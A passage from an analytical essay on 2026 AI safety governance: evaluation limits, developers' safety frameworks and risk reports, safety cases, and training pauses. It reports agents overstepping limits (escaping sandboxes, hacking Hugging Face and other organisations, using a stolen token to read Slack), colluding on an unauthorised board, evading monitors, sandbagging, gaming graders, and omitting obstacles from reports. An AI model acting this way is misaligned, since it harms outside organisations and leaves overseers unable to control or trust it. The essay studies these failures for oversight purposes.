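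METR also explains that it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to evade detection. Even without evasion, gaps in coverage can make a pass misleading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

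The disagreement turns on how likely a dangerous model would be to pass. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous, and a safe model would pass the tests 95% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

| Chance that a dangerous model passes | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 82% |
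| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 90% | 19% | 33% |

If a dangerous model would pass 90% of the time, a pass barely changes the developer's estimate of the danger, but a failure still raises it noticeably. The developer can therefore reasonably treat a failure as a reason to stop and investigate without treating a pass as proof of safety. A pass may be enough for a limited internal trial that the developer can watch and end, but publishing weights also requires good evidence that a dangerous model would have failed.

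### Making a pass mean more

The most direct way to get that evidence is to run the tests on models known to misbehave. Anthropic's experimental model trained on 80 hackable environments would be a useful check, because an alignment test that this model passes is too weak. AISI has used an "auditing game" to compare ten methods for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A test that detects a model trained to misbehave may still miss one that learned to misbehave by accident and does so in different situations, so this check identifies weak tests more reliably than it confirms strong ones.

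Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from logs of real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Sol and Astra each produce a new one with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

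A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance if the tasks are independent, but it may partly reflect the monitor missing more of Astra's severe actions. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe actions and only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 and 85, and the improvement would almost vanish. The real difference in catch rates is probably smaller because many severe actions are visible without the reasoning. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by having people examine a random sample of unflagged runs from both models.

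The simulation wasn't fully convincing either. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This suggests that the awareness visible in the reasoning doesn't explain the whole difference, but the exclusion would have missed any awareness that didn't appear there.

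Realistic tests are hard to build because small clues can reveal that they are tests. AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Testers can use findings like this to remove the clues before they test a model whose release depends on the result.

Independent repetition would catch other errors, including set-up mistakes like the router in Zero Energy. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests and scoring code, so other researchers can run the tests on their own models. Outsiders can't so easily repeat tests that depend on a company's private logs or raw reasoning. METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning, but under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI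 the right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but cautions the public against treating the assessment as formal oversight. It also thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether a model is merely getting better at evading its monitors, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an embedded evaluator might have.

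## Thresholds, risk reports and safety cases

A test result affects a decision only if somebody has settled what should follow from it. AI developers try to settle this in advance by publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

In the basic procedure, a company names a capability threshold, tests whether a model has reached it, adds the safeguards linked to it, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models with this ability, Anthropic promises to maintain filters against dangerous requests, limits on who can bypass the filters, rewards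 for people who find weaknesses in them, and security against theft of the models' weights.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes considerable judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, uses tests with performance levels fixed beforehand. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI also considers expert testing and other evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it couldn't rule out that it had. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. If it accepts the risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable changes that would undermine them.

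At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint board members. The board and the Trust must both approve the decision if it depends heavily on an argument about marginal risk.

### When the danger is the model's own objective

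Developers designed these procedures largely around malicious users. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) notes that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly for human misuse. To prevent misuse, a company can ask what the model would enable someone to do, and then block it. When a model pursues an unintended objective, the company also has to know what the model tends to do and what it has access to.

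Anthropic's threshold for misalignment therefore depends on how a system is used as well as what it can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and concealment. Such a system must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, whether "deliberately or inadvertently". Including inadvertent sabotage matters for misspecified objectives because a model that corrupts safety research to get a better score may not be aiming at a catastrophe.

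This threshold requires less of Anthropic than the weapons threshold does. The company promises that its risk reports will describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to be able to make one itself but doesn't guarantee it.

OpenAI's framework has three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring. At Tier 3, monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". OpenAI's general rule against deploying models with unacceptable risk also applies to loss of control, so on paper the rule is stricter than Anthropic's duty to disclose. But the framework doesn't attach particular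 safeguards to the tiers, and OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

GPT-6 Astra shows how hard the tiers are to apply. It was good at evading monitors that read only its reasoning, but a more sensitive monitor that also saw its actions caught nearly everything. Whether that makes it a Tier 2 model depends on what OpenAI means by "reliably". Tier 3 is even harder to recognise, because a model that evades every monitor produces the same clean record as one that never tries. Tests that tell the model to attempt sabotage can help distinguish the two, provided the model does its best.

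OpenAI also has an older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to severe risks. The 2025 version sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It treats deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards as research topics without thresholds. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI conceded in August that its rules were outdated and began rewriting them.

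The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also exploratory on this point. It calls for checking whether models can understand their situation and get around basic oversight, and proposes an automated monitor of their written reasoning as the first safeguard. How to handle models that can scheme without writing anything readable remains a research question.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a limit on reward hacking itself. OpenAI's examples of severe harm start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and Anthropic's threshold concerns global catastrophe. An agent that invents test results would fall outside both unless the false results led to much greater harm. That is a reasonable scope for rules about catastrophe, but a developer still needs separate rules for ordinary hacks, which are far more common.

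### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version widened this exception to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

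Version 3 of the policy removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's main reason was the replacement argument, and it added that a company that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old rules discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

A decision from two weeks earlier illustrates this incentive. The old policy required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" about the risks from misaligned goals once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Version 3 then removed both the threshold and the requirement to make the case. Under the old policy, Anthropic's own subjective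 judgment could determine whether it had to do this work. The decision doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding the work, since it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

Several weaker promises took the pledge's place. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. It also promises to delay development in certain circumstances, which depend on its competitors:

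| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
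| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation that Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for, and in which a promise to pause would hurt it most. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so. That freedom is valuable, but it doesn't let outsiders hold a company to pausing.

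The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, a very high bar. Such a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI must plausibly have doubled the rate of AI progress. Progress can be measured by effective scale, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean growth of about 81-fold, or two years' progress in one. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a constant overall rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI.

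Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They worried that Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in exchange. They also argue that a company blaming a collective problem should push harder for regulation. They became more positive on closer reading, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and partly because the change did not weaken any existing safeguard.

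Their central argument is that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. This supports withdrawing an unrealistic promise, but not replacing it with one that rarely applies. Anthropic could, for example, have promised a short pause of fixed length after a specified finding. Williams and Freund suggest other modest promises, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

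### A rating of "low"

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk has risen over successive reports. The pilot report of October 2025 called the risk very low but not fully negligible. The April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview still called it very low, but higher than before, and reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, but was not slowing development broadly.

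The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. It considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and copying itself to outside computers. It divides misalignment into kinds that Anthropic already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind,

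risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Much of the reasoning depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The evidence comes from tests in which the models were poor at reasoning without writing out their steps, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving selectively. If they can't hide misconduct well, the absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that little occurred. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert abilities were false.

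A made-up example shows how one mistaken claim could distort a risk estimate. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot hide its behaviour. It puts the probability of some unknown misalignment at 1% and the harm at 100 units, and expects safeguards to prevent half of it. The estimated risk is then 0.5 units. If the model can hide its behaviour, its clean record is less reassuring and the probability might be 5%. The same ability would help the model evade the safeguards, so the unprevented share of the harm might rise to 90%. The risk would then be 4.5 units, nine times the estimate, because the mistaken claim affected two of the three factors.

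Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the models probably lack strong covert abilities for now, but doubts that Anthropic would notice misconduct as reliably as it assumes. In 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access, and in three incidents they attacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old runs, so the models had gone undetected without any unusual skill at hiding.

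He also objects that the report concentrates on intentional harm, whereas the agents in the attack on Hugging Face mostly did damage while pursuing other goals. This gap is important for misspecified objectives, since a list of eight ways to sabotage a company may miss an agent that breaks its monitoring system merely because the system is slowing its task.

Still, the report includes a good deal that Anthropic didn't have to disclose, such as training runs that accidentally exposed the models' reasoning to graders and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. The report moderately improved Mowshowitz's opinion of the company. The disclosed details are more useful than the rating, because a developer can use them to decide what to repair. A rating of "low" can't go into a break-even calculation, which needs a probability.

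### The parts of a safety case

A risk report is more useful for a decision when it takes the form of a safety case. Buhl and colleagues (2024) use this term for an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is low enough to deploy it in a specific way. A safety case contains a claim about a particular system in a particular use, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A good one also includes reasons the argument might fail (rebuttals) and answers to them.

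Developers often present evidence for a safety claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published template for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A model's failure on a hacking test, for example, supports such a claim only if the tester gave the model enough time and tools, and if the test resembles the attacks that matter. If developers write the argument out, critics can challenge specific steps in it.

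Feakins and colleagues come from safety engineering, a field that has long used safety cases. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, and AI researchers cite such industries as a reason to use them. But engineers in those industries begin the case during design and maintain it until they retire the system, while much of the AI work focuses on whether a finished model passes its tests. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the case. If AI developers don't build safety cases throughout development as well, the record of other industries is little evidence of whether theirs will work.

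The same researchers warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to confirm a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research similarly objects that asking developers to argue for safety is bad for their thinking, and says they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. That is good practice, but a company under pressure to launch can still write a bad safety case, which is a reason to have someone else look for rebuttals.

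### A case for internal use

Suppose a developer wants to show that reward hacking by a new coding agent will not cause serious harm within the company over the next three months. Serious harm here means damage that the company can't undo, an intrusion into someone else's systems, or a false research result that changes a decision about safety. A sketch of the case might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Rebuttal |
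|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely takes severe actions to complete a task | Simulated replays of employees' past tasks | The agent may recognise the replays, or they may include too few impossible tasks |
| Access limits stop most of the severe actions | Escape attempts by a model trained to misbehave | One wrong network setting can remove a limit |
| Monitors catch the rest in time to reverse them | Staged sabotage | Unprompted misconduct may look different |
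| False results don't reach important decisions | Experts repeat a sample of the work | Experts may not recognise a false result |

The first three steps work together against harmful actions. OpenAI's replays of internal tasks produced about 630 severe flags per million tasks for Astra. If access limits stop 99% of such actions and monitors catch 95% of the rest, about 0.3 actions should get through per million tasks, with about a 27% chance of at least one. But these safeguards may fail together, since an agent is most likely to get past the access limits in places that nobody monitors. If monitors catch only half of the rest, about three actions should get through, and the chance of at least one rises to 96%. Not every such action would do serious harm, but the safety case needs evidence about how the safeguards perform in combination.

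The last step is the weakest because the agent can produce a false research result without forbidden access and possibly without triggering an alarm, so the other safeguards do little against it. Suppose the agent contributes 2,000 results to safety research, and experts carefully repeat 200 without finding a fault. By the rule of three, the true rate of false results could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 30 among the 2,000. Even this estimate assumes that the experts would recognise every false result, which is hardest in the open-ended research where the company most needs to trust the agent.

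The developer can respond by narrowing the claim. It could let the agent write code for safety experiments but require people to repeat any result that a release decision depends on. The evidence would then come closer to supporting the narrower claim.

The developer should also follow Feakins and colleagues in starting the safety case before training. The case would then include how many training environments were hackable, what the developer repaired, and whether the agent's habits worsened during the run. This evidence can't prove that the agent is safe, but it doesn't depend on the agent behaving naturally during a test. The case should lapse under stated conditions, such as when the agent receives new tools or the monitors start missing staged sabotage.

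### The company as its own judge

The main objection to all of these methods is that the company sets the threshold, gathers the evidence and judges the result, and then profits if the model passes. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as effectively "grading its own homework". Anthropic's policy supports this criticism, since it requires a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information essential to judging the risk. The company's own officers and governing bodies decide whether it does. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't do so for the August report. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside advice.

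Thresholds have also moved as models approached them. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in February, April and July 2026. It gave a reason each time, and a badly worded threshold does need correcting. Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous without crossing it. He thinks they should honour thresholds even when crossing one seems not to matter, because a commitment is meant to bind a company that has found a reason to make an exception.

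Both strict and flexible rules can mislead. A strict rule makes it burdensome to report that a model has crossed a threshold, so the company has a reason to measure in ways that keep the result below it. A flexible rule makes reporting less burdensome but lets the company explain the result away. Goodhart's law predicts the first problem, and the dispute over version 3 is largely about whether the second is worse.

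There is some evidence that self-assessment has value. Anthropic raised its own risk rating and published embarrassing failures. It gives at least 200 employees the unredacted report, offers staff an anonymous way to report violations, and has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. It has also let outsiders disagree in public. After METR saw the unredacted version, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence about Opus 4.6 generally clear. But METR concluded that a later report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its finding of very low risk.

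These practices make it harder for Anthropic to hide bad evidence, but they don't determine what it must do about that evidence. No rating in its policy automatically stops a training run. If Anthropic judged the industry-wide risk to be high and still wanted to proceed because of what its competitors were doing, it could do so after explaining its reasoning and getting approval from the board and the Trust. Under a stronger arrangement, Anthropic would state before training which findings would stop the run, and someone with no stake in the launch would decide whether they had occurred.

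## Cases in which developers paused training or withheld a model

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training and withheld a model. The companies decided for themselves when to stop and resume, and in several cases they stopped only after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems or escaped onto the internet.

| When | Decision | Main reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
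| April | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release | Its skill at finding security flaws | About two months, until a public model with similar abilities |
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its RL environments | New environments arriving faster than staff could vet them | About a month |
| August | OpenAI pauses RL on models meant for release | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
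| Summer | Anthropic pauses its riskier RL environments | Break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI pauses RL and internal use of its frontier models | An agent's escape during training | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Weaknesses in keeping to its authorised scope and reporting its work | Permanent, with a successor in November |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard that it had not yet met | At least six weeks |

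### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that led to OpenAI's August pause began as a test of hacking ability. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the models were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had expected the sandbox to contain them.

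An independent investigation that METR published on 26 August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

If METR is right about the motive, the attack is a large-scale case of agents pursuing what was measured instead of what was intended. METR inferred the motive from the agents' messages to each other and their written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

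OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026) dates the company's discovery to 20 July.

OpenAI had earlier caught models exploiting one of its internal systems, patched the flaws and continued training. In July, it also described a long-running model that often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. The model sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox, as it did during an internal evaluation based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

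The decision to continue was easier to defend at the time than it is now, because the known flaws had an obvious repair and a pause would have taken weeks. But a pause could have been worthwhile even if it probably would not have prevented the attack. For example, if the attack set OpenAI's research back by the equivalent of eight weeks, a two-week pause in early July would have been worthwhile with any more than a 25% chance of preventing it, even ignoring the harm to Hugging Face. The eight-week figure is hypothetical, but OpenAI later paused for two weeks and also had a great deal to rebuild.

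### OpenAI's slowdown in August

OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models from running in any research cluster job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August it announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and test the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August.

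The pause led OpenAI to monitor its models much more widely. It had previously concentrated on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all tool use by Astra. Automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators.

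If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a good stopping rule because it was written before the next emergency and calls for a pause when the teams are unsure. However, it covers only a single activity and does not specify what would make OpenAI stop a whole training programme.

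OpenAI also now applies its main alignment methods at more stages of RL on its most capable models, and is trying to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in rewards, graders, tools or oversight. These changes to training address the source of the problem more directly than a stronger sandbox does, but it is harder to tell whether they have worked.

The company says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gives is that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the model runs it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, monitoring would take up nearly 17% of the capacity available for those runs. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, so permanent monitoring may take much more capacity from the workloads it covers than the pause that led to it.

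Some work on Astra continued throughout in environments that met the new requirements. A significant number of workloads were still paused on 18 August, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. That order makes sense because stopping safety research as well would waste much of the time gained by pausing.

### A second escape

Despite the August repairs, on 20 September an agent in training exploited a configuration error to contact another company's chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused RL training and internal inference for its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

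During the pause, OpenAI kept AI agents running only to attack its own defences. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had cut many of the connections between its training environments and the internet, but had kept some for measurement, record-keeping and authentication services. Business Standard reports that the attacking agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. Some agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet.

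Asking agents to escape is risky, but OpenAI learned more from this exercise than it could have by waiting for another accident. Outsiders also benefited, because one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, and its maintainers have since released fixed versions.

OpenAI also concluded that it could not yet make internet access safe during training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and evaluating frontier models. OpenAI intends to keep them offline until it has adequate safeguards. Keeping them offline is a much simpler protection than monitoring dozens of connections, but it makes it harder to train models for work that depends on the live web.

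OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

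OpenAI announced the resumption three weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not have used the published account to object beforehand. By then the company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it had found in a wider review begun after July. The Hugging Face attack was therefore the most serious known case among many, and most of the others had not led to a separate pause.

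### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of the model's behavior in internal tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", and on how it reported its work to users. Both faults are typical of a misspecified objective, since a model may finish more tasks by exceeding its authority and may please its grader by describing its work too favorably.

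The decision was unusual because OpenAI acted on test results that outsiders would probably not have seen, before any customer had used the model. The delay was fairly short. OpenAI had planned to release 6.1 in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an update.

The evidence for releasing GPT-6.2 is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

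The first of these regressions closely resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold 6.1. But the regression is relative to GPT-6 Astra, so 6.2 could still be a large improvement on 6.1. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing the score that 6.1 failed to reach and 6.2's score on the same test.

To compensate, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened containment of internal training and testing, and limited who could use versions of the model that refuse fewer hacking requests. It also used the model internally under similar controls. This is a reasonable way to release an imperfect model for ordinary work, where a customer can check results such as a spreadsheet.

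There is less reason to be reassured about AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI warns that such models might give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, which could look like ordinary work and distort later safety decisions. A model that leaves out known obstacles is already doing a mild version of this. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, so he interprets similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

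### Anthropic's first pauses

Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April for a different reason, judging it too good at finding security flaws. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, which it described as having similar capabilities. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*, the US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 within days.

This kind of withholding has a fairly clear end point because the main danger is misuse. Anthropic could release similar capabilities once it had safeguards it trusted, although the government's order shows that others may set a different standard. Safeguards against misuse do much less to reduce the risk from a misspecified objective.

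On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had also breached three organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. The breaches dated back to April, and the earliest went unnoticed for about three months. According to Anadolu Agency (July 2026), a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic afterwards paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. In its own post of 31 August, Anthropic specified that it had halted cyber evaluations run by outside organisations and paused its higher-risk RL environments, which suggests that some other training continued. That may have been sensible, because a company that stops only the dangerous work can keep it stopped for longer. But since "paused training" can refer to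 anything from a few environments to all of a company's training, the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much training stopped.

The April freeze on changes to RL environments had been even narrower, but it dealt with flawed graders before they caused a known break-in. Of these decisions, it was the most directly aimed at misspecified objectives.

### Anthropic's steps in November

On 30 November Anthropic announced several steps, including moving the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January 2027. No particular incident prompted these steps. The company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for those models than it had at the time, and it delayed pretraining mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*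 (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's other measures. Over the previous few months, the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, and it was moving more than 100 others. It had begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was reviewing its RL environments and pretraining data. Small-scale research and development continued.

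Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Security and safety research is exempt once the company has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it is used to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait.

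The cost of the 14-day wait depends on how much the new model would speed up research, because staff can keep using its predecessor. If research with the new model goes s times as fast, the wait sets the company back by

14 × (s − 1) / s days

The loss is a little over two days for a model that makes research 20% faster and seven days for one that doubles its speed. The rule therefore loses little time when the improvement is modest, but a substantial amount when a model would greatly accelerate AI research, which is when people most need time to study it.

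A two-week wait is long enough for many automated tests, and much longer than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra, but it may be too short to discover habits that appear only in long projects. The wait also begins after training ends, so it would not have prevented the September escape, which happened during training. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier.

News accounts differ on how far Anthropic has also stopped releasing models. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic is withholding new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists "pausing model launches" among the practices Anthropic has already adopted, a phrase that could also refer to past cases such as Mythos Preview. A hold on releases would reduce the risk to customers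 and the public, but it would not protect the company from what its unreleased models do internally.

### What critics make of six weeks

Lifland's low estimate of the delay's effect assumes that Anthropic's researchers will spend the six weeks on other improvements.

Archimedes, a reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether the "delay" might just be part of Anthropic's normal cycle. The company might have finished pretraining some models and be about to use the time and computing power for post-training. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that somebody inside the company would probably expose a deception.

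Young's reply is a fair answer to the suspicion that Anthropic lied outright, but Anthropic could shift computing power to post-training without lying. Six extra weeks of RL in flawed environments could make the problem of misspecified objectives worse, while spending that time repairing the environments first would reduce it. Anthropic says it is reviewing the environments, and it could address the suspicion about computing power by publishing how it used the chips it had set aside for pretraining.

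RogerDearnaley, another commenter, thinks critics should count moving researchers from capabilities to safety as a sacrifice, in addition to the delay. This seems right, because a delayed pretraining run can go ahead unchanged in January, while the more than 100 people who moved will do less capability work for as long as they stay in their new jobs. He also says that OpenAI had to slow down by about as much in the autumn because of its own safety problems. OpenAI's two dated pauses in RL add up to 25 days, which is shorter than six weeks but not trivial, so Anthropic may have lost less ground to its closest rival than the length of its own delay suggests.

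Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. The rise is weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay, because Amodei's essay contained other news. It described how Claude was speeding up Anthropic's own software development, and Mynavi News reports that shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell. Still, the case shows that investors do not punish every delay.

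According to Freedom Bunker, Google, by contrast, released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, although Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Anthropic might hesitate to extend its delay in January, when it will have to judge its own progress while a competitor keeps launching products. Google's frequent releases don't show that its models are unsafe, and its testing may have been thorough.

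### Rules and reactions

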